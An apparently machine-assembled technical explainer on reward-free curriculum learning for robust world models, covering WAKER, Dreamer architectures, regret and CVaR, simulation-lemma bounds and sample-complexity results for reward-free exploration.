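# Reward-free curriculum learning for training robust world models in reinforcement learning

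## World models, reward-free training and environment curricula

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. A world model is a learned predictor of how an environment responds to the agent's actions. An agent with a good world model can practise inside the model's predictions instead of in the environment, even on tasks that nobody had in mind when the model was trained. How well this works depends on the environments in which the agent gathered the model's training data. Reward-free curriculum learning methods choose those environments automatically, without using the reward of any task. The goal is robustness, meaning that a policy (a rule for acting) learned inside the model should still work in hard and unfamiliar environments. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (Rigter, Jiang and Posner, 2023) introduced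 the first such method, WAKER.

### A walker on uneven ground

One example is the walker, a simulated two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane. Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018) released it in *DeepMind Control Suite*, a set of standard tests for reinforcement learning. Rigter and colleagues put the walker on hilly ground and generate new hills for every episode, which is one attempt from a fresh start to a cut-off. The amplitude, from 0 to 1, sets the height of the hills, and the length scale, from 0.2 to 2, sets their width. High amplitude with a short length scale makes steep, jagged ground.

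The *state* is everything about the present that affects what happens next. For the walker's body, it consists of 18 numbers giving positions and velocities. An *action* is what the agent does at one time step. Here it is six numbers, which *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026) describes as torques at the joints. The *reward* arrives after each step and defines the task. For standing, it rises as the torso comes upright and reaches a minimum height. Walking and running add a term for forward speed, and the reward for flipping depends on the torso's spin. Each reward stays between 0 and 1, and an evaluation lasts 1,000 steps, so total scores run from 0 to 1,000. Only the reward changes between these tasks, while the body and physics stay the same, which is why reward-free training is worth trying.

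The *policy* is in practice a neural network that turns what the agent knows into an action. A good policy earns a high *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the example of a reward of 1 that, at γ = 0.99, is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. The agent looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99.

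At each step, the agent receives a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels instead of the state. A still image shows where the legs are but not how fast they are moving, and it does not give the terrain's amplitude and length scale as numbers. Because of this *partial observability*, the agent must remember past images and actions to act well. Unlike the legs' speed, the amplitude and length scale stay fixed for a whole episode and then change. Such an environment setting is usually written θ, here the pair (amplitude, length scale), and Θ is the set of all allowed settings. The probability of the next state depends on the current state, the action and θ.

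### Inside a Dreamer-type world model

People use the term "world model" loosely. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces it to an early control system by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which one module learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions, and follows it to present-day video generators. Work on reward-free curricula mostly uses a narrower kind, which compresses the agent's history into a compact internal (latent) state and predicts how that state changes with each action. The standard example is Dreamer. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes its third version in full.

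Dreamer's latent state has two components, a memory hₜ and a code zₜ, and four networks work on them at each time step t:

- A recurrent network updates the memory from its last value, the last code and the last action: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).
- An encoder reads the new image xₜ together with the memory and produces the code zₜ.
- A dynamics predictor guesses that same code from the memory alone, without the image.
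- A decoder reconstructs the image from hₜ and zₜ.

Training uses stored sequences of real experience to reduce two mismatches. The first is between the reconstructed image and the real one, and reducing it keeps the code informative. The second is between the code the dynamics predictor predicts and the code the encoder produces from the image. Reducing it mainly adjusts the predictor, but a term with a tenth of the weight also adjusts the encoder to make its codes easier to predict. The second mismatch matters most for what follows, because if the predictor can match the encoder's code without using the image, the model can keep running when no more images arrive.

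WAKER's experiments used DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3. According to *MuDreamer* (2024), DreamerV2 replaced continuous latent codes with categorical ones, and DreamerV3 added changes that stabilise learning across very different tasks. Dreamer 4, presented in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), replaces the recurrent network with a transformer and learns first from video. Its policy still learns in imagination, so the 2023 curriculum results rest on an ageing architecture but an approach that is still in use.

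To train in imagination, the agent first encodes a stored stretch of real walking into a set of latent starting states. From each of these, the policy picks an action and the dynamics predictor supplies the next latent state. This repeats for 15 steps in the implementation of Rigter and colleagues, without using images or the simulator. A reward predictor scores every imagined state, and another network, the critic, estimates the return that would follow the last one. The learning algorithm then calculates how small changes in the actions would alter the predicted return, and adjusts the policy to raise it.

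Imagined rollouts are kept short because each predicted state feeds the next prediction, so small errors compound. Murphy therefore recommends starting from states the agent has actually visited and not straying too far from them. The critic must then estimate the return beyond the rollout. DreamerV3 imagines 16 steps at γ = 0.997, so with a steady reward, about 95% of the discounted return lies beyond those steps.

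*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the dynamics model and the reward predictor can each be wrong separately. The dynamics model may predict that a foot grips a slope where it would really slide, or the reward predictor may assign the wrong speed to a correctly predicted motion. A curriculum over terrains targets errors in the dynamics, but it also affects the reward predictor because both usually learn from the same stored walks.

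### First the data, then the task

Reward-free training splits learning into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent has no task. An exploration policy moves the walker, often to maximize an intrinsic reward, a signal such as surprise or novelty that the agent computes for itself. The agent stores all of this experience and trains the world model on it. The exploration policy can also learn in imagination, by seeking imagined states where the world model's predictions are uncertain.

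The task phase begins when somebody supplies a reward function, such as one for running. The agent labels each step in its stored data with the reward it would have earned. A reward predictor learns from these labels, and a new task policy then trains inside the world model on the predicted rewards. The result is *zero-shot* if the policy is tested without any task-directed practice in the real environment, and *few-shot* if it first gets a small, fixed amount of such practice.

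Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, show the protocol in current use, on DreamerV3. They use separate exploration and task policies that share one world model. Task rewards may train a reward predictor and a task policy, but these don't influence the world model or where the agent explores. In practice, "reward-free" has to mean that rewards have no such influence, even if they are available. In one few-shot test, the agent explores for a million steps in the walker's standing environment and then practices running for 200,000 steps. The task data updates the world model during those later steps, so a few-shot score measures reward-free preparation plus some ordinary reward-driven training.

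Reward-free training lets an agent reuse one body of data for many tasks. Rigter and colleagues test their walker on standing, walking, running, flipping and walking backwards. However, the data may not cover the behaviour a task requires. If the walker never did anything like running while exploring, no stored step earns a high running reward, and the reward predictor has to extrapolate to identify steps that would.

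### One model for every terrain

Amplitude and length scale vary continuously, so it is impossible to train a separate model for each terrain. Even with only a few terrains, separate models would be a poor choice because the walker does not know at test time which terrain it is on. Rigter and colleagues train a single model on all settings and give two reasons. First, the model can use its recurrent memory to infer the setting from experience, since a few stumbles are good evidence of rough ground. Second, data from one terrain can improve the model's predictions on similar terrains. Each setting then occupies its own region of the latent space, and one policy defined over the whole space serves every terrain.

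But the terrains now share a fixed amount of experience, about 7.4 million steps per run in the walker experiments. The usual way to divide it is *domain randomisation*, which draws θ at random from a fixed distribution, normally a uniform one. Rigter and colleagues class terrains with an amplitude of at least 0.8 and a length scale of at most 0.4 as the most complex. Uniform sampling picks one of these about once in 45 episodes, while one episode in five takes place on nearly flat ground, with an amplitude below 0.2. Once the model predicts walking on flat ground well, further flat episodes improve it little, but it may still have too little data on the most complex terrains.

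Domain randomisation samples terrains uniformly, which gives the right training mixture if the tests also draw terrains uniformly and only the average score matters. Departing from uniform sampling can make sense if the bad terrains matter more than their frequency warrants, or if they need more data for the same improvement.

A *curriculum* replaces the fixed distribution with a rule that changes during training. Only the choice of θ for the next episode has to change; the world model, exploration policy and budget size can stay the same. The difficulty is deciding what to base the rule on. In unsupervised environment design (UED), the main family of automatic curricula, a "teacher" algorithm scores every setting and favours those with high scores. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) describes domain randomisation as the limiting case in which all settings score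 the same. More selective methods, such as Prioritised Level Replay, typically score a setting by its estimated regret.

### Regret, minimax regret and CVaR

*Regret* is the gap between the best return that any policy could get in an environment and the return that a given policy gets there. Write V(π, θ) for the expected return of policy π on terrain θ, and V*(θ) for the best possible one. Then:

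Regret(π, θ) = V*(θ) − V(π, θ)

*Minimax regret* is the aim of making the largest regret over all terrains as small as possible:

choose π to minimise max over θ in Θ of Regret(π, θ)

Invented scores for two walking policies show how this differs from more familiar aims.

| Terrain | Best possible | Policy A | Regret of A | Policy B | Regret of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 950 | 940 | 10 | 850 | 100 |
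| Rolling | 900 | 850 | 50 | 780 | 120 |
| Steep | 600 | 350 | 250 | 500 | 100 |
| Nearly impassable | 60 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 20 |

Policy A has the better average score (547.5 against 542.5) and the better worst score (50 against 40), but minimax regret selects B because its largest regret is 120, compared with 250 for A. The worst score comes from terrain on which no policy can do much, so it is a very poor measure of skill. Regret discounts that terrain and reveals A's real weakness on steep terrain. This is the main argument for regret as a measure of robustness. The same table also supports the argument against it. B scores about 80 points lower than A on the terrains where A is good, so someone who expects mostly gentle ground would be right to prefer A.

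Regret is also hard to compute in practice because it depends on the best possible return, which is unknown for a walker on random hills. Rigter and colleagues therefore report *CVaR at 10%* (conditional value at risk), the average over the worst tenth of test runs. They draw 100 terrains uniformly, run the policy on each, and average the ten lowest scores. Suppose one policy scores 900 on 90 terrains and 300 on the other ten, for a mean of 840 and a CVaR of 300. Another scores 850 on 90 and 600 on ten, for a mean of 825 and a CVaR of 600. The second policy is far more robust by CVaR, though its mean is 15 points lower.

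CVaR is a loose proxy for minimax regret. It does not adjust for terrain on which every policy must do badly, so it can rank methods evaluated on the same terrains but cannot show how much room for improvement remains. It also does not measure the true worst case. Of 100 terrains drawn uniformly, only about two fall in the steepest corner, so the other eight of the worst ten are milder.

### What more data can and cannot teach

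A reward-free curriculum cannot score terrains by regret, because calculating regret requires a reward. It can instead score them by how much the world model still has to learn about them, provided it distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of data. For example, the model may have little data on the walker landing on steep slopes, and more landings would fix that. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness, and no amount of data removes it. For example, the model cannot predict the hills beyond the edge of the picture, because the generator draws new ones every episode and nothing the agent has seen determines them.

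Prediction error reflects both epistemic uncertainty and randomness in the environment. A curriculum that selects environments by prediction error could keep returning to ones where the errors come only from chance, and the model would learn nothing from them. *Ensemble disagreement* is the variance among the predictions of several models trained on the same data. It estimates epistemic uncertainty because models with plenty of data converge on the same average prediction, even for a random outcome, while models with little data tend to differ.

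By 2023 researchers had most of these pieces, but in separate lines of work. UED methods chose environments but needed a task reward to do so. Reward-free exploration methods needed no reward, and some already used ensemble disagreement to choose actions, but they did not choose the environment. This is a serious limit for the walker, because θ stays fixed until the episode ends, so no exploration policy can turn a flat episode into a steep one. WAKER combined the two lines by replacing regret with the world model's estimated error on each terrain. Reward-based environment design continued to develop separately. In 2025, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues extended UED beyond a single fixed task by generating tasks along with the environments, each task with its own reward.

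## Theory linking a world model's worst error to an agent's worst regret

WAKER scores a terrain by the world model's prediction error on it, whereas earlier methods used regret, which measures lost reward. To justify this change, Rigter and colleagues prove that if the model's worst error is small enough, the best policy inside the model has low regret in the real environment, whatever the task. The proof is short, and the debatable parts are mostly its assumptions and the size of its constants.

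### Regret without a known task

Ordinary minimax regret selects a policy for a known task. Before the task is known, the only thing to select is the world model itself. Suppose that somebody trains a model W, and that an adversary then picks both a terrain θ and a reward function R. The agent finds the policy that earns the most inside W for that terrain and reward, written π̂, and then has to use it in the real environment. The *Reward-Free Minimax Regret* problem asks for the model that leaves the adversary the least room to do harm:

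choose W to minimise max over θ and R of Regret(π̂, θ, R)

R can be any function that gives each state and action a reward between 0 and 1. It could reward walking or flipping, but also holding the left knee at one exact angle on the steepest slope. Covering every such function is a very strong requirement, because a model that is excellent for every sensible task can still fail on a contrived one.

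Rigter and colleagues make two assumptions:

- **Planning:** for any terrain and reward, the agent can find π̂, the best policy inside the model. They consider this reasonable because the model supplies unlimited imagined practice, though they concede that real training only gets close to the optimum.
- **Encoding:** the encoder turns the walker's history into a latent state that loses nothing of importance. Some exact dynamics function T then exists on the latent space, and under T every policy earns exactly what it would earn in reality.

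The model's learned dynamics, T̂, may differ from T. Under the encoding assumption, that difference is the only thing wrong with the model.

### From prediction error to lost return

For a given latent state and action, T and T̂ each give a probability distribution over the next latent state. *Total variation distance* (TV) measures how far apart two distributions P and Q are:

TV(P, Q) = ½ × the sum over all outcomes x of |P(x) − Q(x)|

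The total variation (TV) distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Suppose the walker's foot grips a slope with probability 0.7 and slips with probability 0.3, while the model predicts 0.8 and 0.2. The TV distance is then 0.1. This measure does not count pure chance as error, so a model that predicts 0.7 and 0.3 has no error even though it cannot predict which outcome will come next.

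The *simulation lemma* turns this one-step error into an error in return. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in 2002, in work on exploration. Write V(π) for the return of a policy π in the real environment and V̂(π) for its return inside the model, with the terrain and reward fixed. In the version that Rigter and colleagues prove,

|V̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ 2γ/(1−γ)² × E[TV(T̂, T)]

The expectation E runs over the latent states and actions that π visits inside the model, with later steps counting for less.

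The proof compares the real and imagined returns step by step along one imagined trajectory. At each step, both returns contain the same immediate reward, which cancels and leaves a difference in the value of the next state. Part of this difference arises because T̂ and T lead to different next states. The rest is the gap between V̂ and V at the next state, which is the original comparison moved one step later and multiplied by γ. Repeating the argument gives a sum of one-step errors with weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1−γ). Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, every value lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so a one-step error can change the expected value by at most 2 × TV/(1−γ). Multiplying this bound by the sum of the weights gives the constant in the lemma. One factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from the number of steps at which an error can occur, and the other from the amount of future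 reward each error can affect.

The lemma compares one policy in two worlds, whereas regret compares two policies in one world. Let π* be the best policy in the real environment. Adding and subtracting the imagined returns gives

Regret(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because π̂ is the best policy inside the model. The outer brackets measure how far the model undervalues π* and overvalues π̂, and the lemma limits both. The result is Proposition 1:

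Regret(π̂) ≤ 2γ/(1−γ)² × (E[TV] along π* + E[TV] along π̂)

For example, suppose the best gait earns 80 in reality but 70 in the model, while a clumsier gait earns 60 in reality and 71 in the model. The agent picks the clumsier gait and loses 20 points. The two valuation errors are 10 and 11, and their sum of 21 is larger than the loss.

### Removing the reward from the bound

Proposition 1 is no use during exploration, because both π* and π̂ depend on a reward that nobody has supplied yet. Rigter and colleagues therefore bring in an exploration policy, π_expl, which they define for each terrain as the policy that meets the largest expected TV error inside the model. By definition, neither π* nor π̂ can meet more error than π_expl does. Replacing both expectations with the larger one gives

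Regret(π̂, θ, R) ≤ 4γ/(1−γ)² × E[TV] along π_expl, for every R

The right-hand side no longer contains a reward. Taking the maximum over terrains leads to the *Minimax World Model Error* problem:

choose T̂ to minimise max over θ of E[TV] along π_expl

This is WAKER's target. It still contains the unknown T, so the algorithm uses ensemble disagreement to estimate the error. The expectation is over imagined states, so the agent can also train its exploration policy in imagination.

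### What the numbers amount to

With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can have regret above 1/(1−γ). The bound is informative only when it is below this maximum, which requires an expected error below (1−γ)/(4γ).

| Discount factor γ | Multiplier 4γ/(1−γ)² | Largest possible regret | Error must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 360 | 10 | 0.028 |
| 0.99 | 39,600 | 100 | 0.0025 |
| 0.997 | about 443,000 | 333 | 0.00075 |

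An error just under the threshold guarantees almost nothing about regret. To guarantee regret of at most 10 out of 100 at γ = 0.99, the expected error has to be about 0.00025.

These are tiny errors. If the truth and the prediction for a single coordinate, such as the height of a foot, are bell curves of the same width, a TV distance of 0.0025 means the predicted centre is off by only about 0.6% of a standard deviation. A point prediction that misses the true next state even slightly has a TV distance of 1. The theory requires small TV error, but many models minimise squared error, which does not guarantee small TV error without further assumptions. Jiang (2024) argues in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that this mismatch helps explain why learned models accumulate error so badly in practice. DreamerV2 is better suited to a TV bound than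 a point predictor because it predicts a distribution over categorical codes. However, Rigter and colleagues report image errors and ensemble disagreement, not TV distances, so their results cannot show whether the bound was informative in any of their runs.

Some of the looseness is easy to remove. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the lemma with the same constant, 2γ/(1−γ)², but it allows negative rewards, which double the range of possible values. When rewards are between 0 and 1, the 2 is unnecessary, and dropping it halves the regret bound. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) presents the classical lemma with half the constant, once its distances are converted to TV.

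Lobel and Parr also explain why the bound climbs past the largest possible regret. The standard proof counts the same probability as lost again and again, although a walker that has already fallen for good in the model cannot fall a second time. They track how much the real and imagined state distributions still overlap after each step. If the TV error is at most ε in every state and the rewards are exact, the error in a policy's value is at most

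1/(1−γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1−ε))

Doubling this gives a bound on regret, by the same argument as in Proposition 1. At γ = 0.99, the three versions compare as follows.

| TV error | 4γ/(1−γ)² × error | 2γ/(1−γ)² × error | Overlap bound, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.001 | 39.6 | 19.8 | 18.0 |
| 0.0025 | 99 | 49.5 | 39.7 |
| 0.01 | 396 | 198 | 99.5 |

The overlap bound stays informative up to an error of about 0.01, four times the original threshold. But it cannot simply replace the bound behind WAKER, because its ε must bound the error in every state, while WAKER's target uses the average error along one policy's path.

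The example Lobel and Parr use to prove their bound tight also shows that the large constants are not just an artefact of the algebra. For the walker, the example becomes a robot that stands still for ever and earns 1 per step, for a discounted return of 100 at γ = 0.99. If the model wrongly includes a 1% chance per step of a fall with no recovery, the predicted return drops to about 50. An error of 0.01 halves the predicted return because it recurs at every step and its effect is permanent. The same error would change the predicted return very little if the walker recovered at once, but the bound treats the two cases alike.

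### A bound in one direction

Rigter and colleagues' derivation shows that small model error guarantees small regret, but not that large error forces large regret. Their introduction therefore goes too far in calling the robust reward-free problem "equivalent" to minimising the model's maximum expected error. Later in the paper they describe the error problem as an approximation, and on their conference slides they claim only an upper bound. A perfect model solves both problems, since zero error means zero regret. With limited data or a limited network, however, the model with the smallest worst error may not have the smallest worst regret.

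A world model can have a large error even when the agent using it has zero regret. For example, suppose a camera labels passing clouds, and the reward depends on the current cloud and its label. The labels don't affect the weather, so the best policy is to give each cloud the label with the highest reward. An agent can find this policy even if its model predicts the next cloud very badly, as long as the model also treats labels as having no effect on the weather. The agent then has zero regret for every reward function of this kind, while its model's TV error can be as high as 1.

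There is a partial converse, but it needs richer tasks. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that pursue sequences of up to n sub-goals, and whose success rate on every such goal is within a fraction δ of the best possible. They show how to recover the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone. The method offers the agent two incompatible goals and observes which it pursues. The cloud-watcher, for instance, might have to commit at the outset to "at most three of the next ten clouds bring rain" or to "more than three", and it can only commit well if it has some estimate of the chance of rain. For a transition with true probability P, the error of the recovered estimate is at most

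√(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)))

With P = 0.5, n = 50 and δ = 0.1, this comes to about 0.11. Richens and colleagues prove that no method can recover anything from agents that are good only at goals one step ahead, which fits the camera example.

The later paper *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends this result to agents that act at random and see only part of the state, which is closer to the walker's situation. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026), also later, assumes only low average regret and proves that, under partial observability, an agent that achieves it must have something like a memory of its beliefs. An earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), proved a related result for agents that cope with shifts in their environment: the error in the recovered causal model grows linearly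 with regret while regret is small.

These theorems do not restore the equivalence, because they concern a model that an outsider could extract from the policy, not the dynamics network in which the policy trained. They also allow errors where those errors do little damage. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent need not learn rare transitions. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that agents often succeed with a completely wrong model of irrelevant dynamics. They replace the uniform guarantee with a separate one for each transition, which applies only where the agent performs well on goals that isolate that transition. With the same P, n and δ as above, their limit is about 0.04. They also prove that no imperfect agent in a broad class (deterministic agents that act on the current state and goal) can keep a uniform success guarantee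 as goals grow arbitrarily deep. This result is a reason not to take the maximum over all reward functions too literally, because the worst case over every conceivable task may be a poor guide to the tasks anyone will set.

### How much the assumptions hide

The planning assumption is the easiest to relax. If training in imagination stops η points short of the best policy inside the model, the middle bracket in the derivation can be as large as η, and the regret bound grows by η. *Network World Models as Environments for Algorithm Design on Complex Systems* (2026) includes such a term in a similar theorem. The proof also leaves out reward prediction error, because it uses the true reward inside the model, while in practice the agent learns the reward from stored data. The classical lemma has a term for this error. At γ = 0.99, a reward error of up to 0.05 per step can add as much as 10 points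 of regret, and WAKER's target does not measure it.

Dropping the encoding assumption weakens the guarantee much more. If an encoder gives every image the same code, the dynamics network predicts the next code perfectly and the latent error is zero on every terrain, but the agent can't tell one image from another. Low latent error therefore guarantees nothing unless the encoder is good. Jiang explains that training can push an encoder in this direction because the encoder produces the codes that the dynamics network has to predict, so it can lower the loss by making them easier to predict instead of more informative. Dreamer's image decoder works against this, but a code can keep an image recognisable and still lose details that affect future reward.

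*Two Actions from One State* (2026) accounts for encoder error as well as dynamics error in the simpler case of a deterministic, fully observed environment. Its regret bound for a planner that looks H steps ahead adds the dynamics error to 1 + L^H times the encoder error, where L limits how much the model can stretch a small difference in one step. Over 15 steps, the multiplier is about 5 for L = 1.1 and about 16 for L = 1.2. Better dynamics cannot remove the encoder term. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) also separates the two errors and finds that they damage different parts of the learned model. *Towards Unraveling and Improving Generalization in World Models* (2025) supports the assumption by proving that a suitable convolutional network can make the encoder's error small, but it does not prove that training will find such a network.

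The encoding assumption also ignores the time an agent needs to work out which terrain it is on. If the first image looks the same on two terrains that differ further on, the encoder must give both the same latent state. The exact dynamics from that state differ between the terrains, so no single function T can be exact for both. Problem 1 also allows a different best policy for each terrain, as if the agent already knew the setting. In the experiments, a single policy has to work on every terrain and infer the setting as it goes, and the bound does not cover any reward it loses while doing so.

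The proof also assumes an ideal exploration policy. The inequality holds because π_expl finds the largest error that any policy could find, which a trained exploration policy is not guaranteed to do. If it finds only half of the maximum error, the true bound is twice the one calculated from the measured error, and if it never tries running, it can miss every error that matters for running. Rigter and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on adequate exploration as a limitation and expect it to matter more in more complex environments.

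### From a target to a sampling rule

The bound is loose, but it supports collecting data to reduce the model's error on the terrain where it is largest, and to reduce the errors a policy would find if it searched for them. Ordinary model training instead lowers the average error on whatever data the agent happens to have. One prediction that experiments can test is that training only on the steepest terrain should work badly, because the largest error can move to terrain the agent no longer visits.

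The bound does not prove that WAKER's sampling rule reaches the target. Collecting more data where the error is high is a sensible heuristic, but extra data will not help if the network is too small to represent steep terrain, and gains there may reduce accuracy elsewhere. Such guarantees exist for simpler problems. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, study a learner that can draw examples from any of k fixed distributions and must minimise its worst-case error across them. Their adaptive algorithm comes within ε of the best achievable result using roughly (d + k)/ε² examples, where d measures the complexity of the class of predictors. It returns a randomised predictor, and they prove that requiring one deterministic predictor from the class can take far more data. The theorem does not apply to WAKER, because WAKER trains a single network on a continuous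 range of terrains and its exploration policy keeps changing the data each terrain yields.

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) come closer in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, which sets up a game where one player improves the model while an opponent looks for the policy whose real and simulated returns differ most. Their central theorem bounds that difference by γL_v times the total discounted model error that an error-seeking policy can collect in the real environment, where the constant L_v limits how sharply value changes between neighbouring states. They call this a duality, though it too is a bound in one direction. The improvement comes from measuring error with the Wasserstein distance instead of TV. The Wasserstein distance depends on how far apart two predictions are, so a prediction that is slightly off counts as a small error.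 This lets L_v replace one of the two factors of 1/(1−γ).

For smooth tasks this can be a large improvement. It fits the reward-free setting less well, because the set of all reward functions includes ones that jump abruptly, for which no finite L_v exists. Dann and colleagues assume the reward is known in their main analysis.

They also prove a convergence result, which WAKER lacks. If the model and the sampling distribution are each updated by a method whose average shortfall against the best fixed choice shrinks to zero, their averages over time approach an equilibrium of the game. However, this sampling distribution is over states and actions rather than environment settings, and a guarantee about returns still requires data that covers every policy of interest.

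Dann and colleagues tested their method on five simulated control problems, starting with data that under-represented difficult regions, such as those with ground contact. The method cut prediction error in those regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with ordinary training. On the pendulum, the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076 while the error in difficult regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081, as one would expect from training that targets the worst case. The baseline used only the initial biased data, so the comparison does not separate the effect of better-chosen data from that of the new training objective.

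Some curricula that use rewards also draw on the link between error and regret. *TRACED* (2025) adds a transition-prediction error to a standard reward-based estimate of regret, on the ground that the standard estimate leaves out mistakes about dynamics. Its proof that this tightens the estimate uses an upper limit on the regret due to those mistakes in place of the actual amount. When the mistakes cause no regret, as with the cloud-watching camera, the added term makes the estimate worse.

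## Theory on what it costs not to know the reward

The regret bound behind WAKER assumes a world model that is accurate enough for every reward. It does not establish how much data such a model needs, or whether an agent that knows its task could manage with far less. Theorists have almost completely answered these questions for small worlds with a finite number of states. There is also an argument that accuracy for every reward is the wrong target, and a reply based on theorems about agents with many goals.

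### Exploring a finite world without a reward

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, consider an environment with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. The agent records K episodes without receiving any reward. Someone, possibly an adversary who has studied the data, then chooses a reward function with values between 0 and 1 per step, and the agent must compute a policy from its records without exploring further. The policy's average return must be within ε of the best possible, and K must be large enough that, with high probability, this holds for every reward function at once.

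Their algorithm explores in two stages. First, for each state and time step, it defines a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. EULER, an existing reinforcement learning algorithm, uses this reward to learn how to get there. On arrival the agent acts at random, so that it tries every action. In the second stage, the agent repeatedly draws one of these policies, plays an episode with it and stores the result. Once the real reward is given, the agent counts how often each action led from each state to each next state, turns the counts into probabilities and plans in the resulting model.

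Some states are almost impossible to reach, so the agent can't learn much about them. Jin and colleagues prove that it doesn't need to learn about a state that no policy reaches with probability above ε/(2SH²), because such a state contributes too little to any return to matter. For the remaining states, they prove that no policy takes a given action in a given state more than 2SAH times as often as that state and action appear together in the stored data. With enough data, this coverage guarantee lets the agent evaluate any policy under any reward to within ε. The proof then finishes with the same three-bracket argument as Proposition 1.

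The algorithm needs about S²AH⁵/ε² episodes, plus a term that matters less as ε shrinks. All the rates here omit constants and logarithms. Jin and colleagues also prove that every algorithm needs at least on the order of S²AH²/ε² episodes. If the agent knows its one reward from the start, the comparable rate is SAH²/ε². Not knowing the reward therefore multiplies the number of episodes needed by the number of states.

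### Where the extra factor comes from

Suppose an action leads to one of 100 states with equal probability, and the agent has tried it n times. If the reward is fixed beforehand, each next state has a fixed value, say between 0 and 1, and the agent only has to estimate one average. Its typical error is at most 0.5/√n. Suppose instead that an adversary sees the estimated probabilities before choosing the reward, and assigns value 1 to the states whose probability the agent has overestimated and 0 to the rest. Each estimate is off by about 0.08/√n, but the overestimates add up to about 4/√n. This is eight times the 0.5/√n for a fixed reward, and because errors shrink with the square root of the number of tries, the agent needs about 64 times as many tries for the same accuracy. That multiple grows in proportion to the number of states. The sum of the overestimates is also the TV distance between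 the estimated and true distributions, which is the measure of error in WAKER's bound.

Jin and colleagues use the same situation in their lower bound. A start state leads to many final states with almost equal probabilities, and an agent that does well under exponentially many rewards must have learned those probabilities accurately. Jin and colleagues place many such start states at the bottom of a branching tree that the agent can navigate freely, so it has to learn the probabilities for each one separately. The resulting bound has a factor of S for the states that transitions lead from, as the usual lower bounds for a known reward do, and a second factor of S for the states they lead to.

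### Tighter rates and shorter lists of tasks

The gap between H⁵ and H² took six years to close. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) reached H⁴ by directly shrinking the error in the value of every policy under every reward, without EULER or any similar algorithm. Ménard and colleagues then reached H³ with an exploration bonus that falls as 1/n with the number of visits n, where earlier methods used 1/√n. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists these two results as H² and H because it caps an episode's total reward at 1 instead of H. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, proved that H³ is the best possible when the dynamics may change from one step to the next. When the dynamics stay the same, as the walker's physics does, the best possible is H². The known-reward rates for these two cases also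 differ by a factor of H, so under the same assumption about dynamics, the reward-free rate is always larger than the known-reward rate by one factor of S.

The walker won't be given every conceivable task, though. Jin and colleagues left open whether exploration would need fewer episodes for a short list of rewards, fixed in advance but hidden from the agent. Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020) showed in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that it would. They took a standard algorithm that adds a bonus for rarely tried actions, set its reward to zero, and proved that log(N) × SAH⁵/ε² episodes are enough for N tasks. This bound grows with S rather than S², and going from ten tasks to a thousand only triples it. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the rate to SAH³/ε², the same as for a single known reward.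 Their result allows any number of tasks up to a polynomial in S, A and H, provided the choice of tasks doesn't depend on the data.

For example, take 100 states, 4 actions, episodes of 10 steps and ε = 0.2, which is 2% of the largest possible return.

| Rewards to prepare for | Dynamics | Leading term | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, known | Same at every step | SAH²/ε² | 1 million |
| Any | Same at every step | S²AH²/ε² | 100 million |
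| One, known | May change with the step | SAH³/ε² | 10 million |
| Polynomially many, hidden | May change with the step | SAH³/ε² | 10 million |
| Any | May change with the step | S²AH³/ε² | 1 billion |

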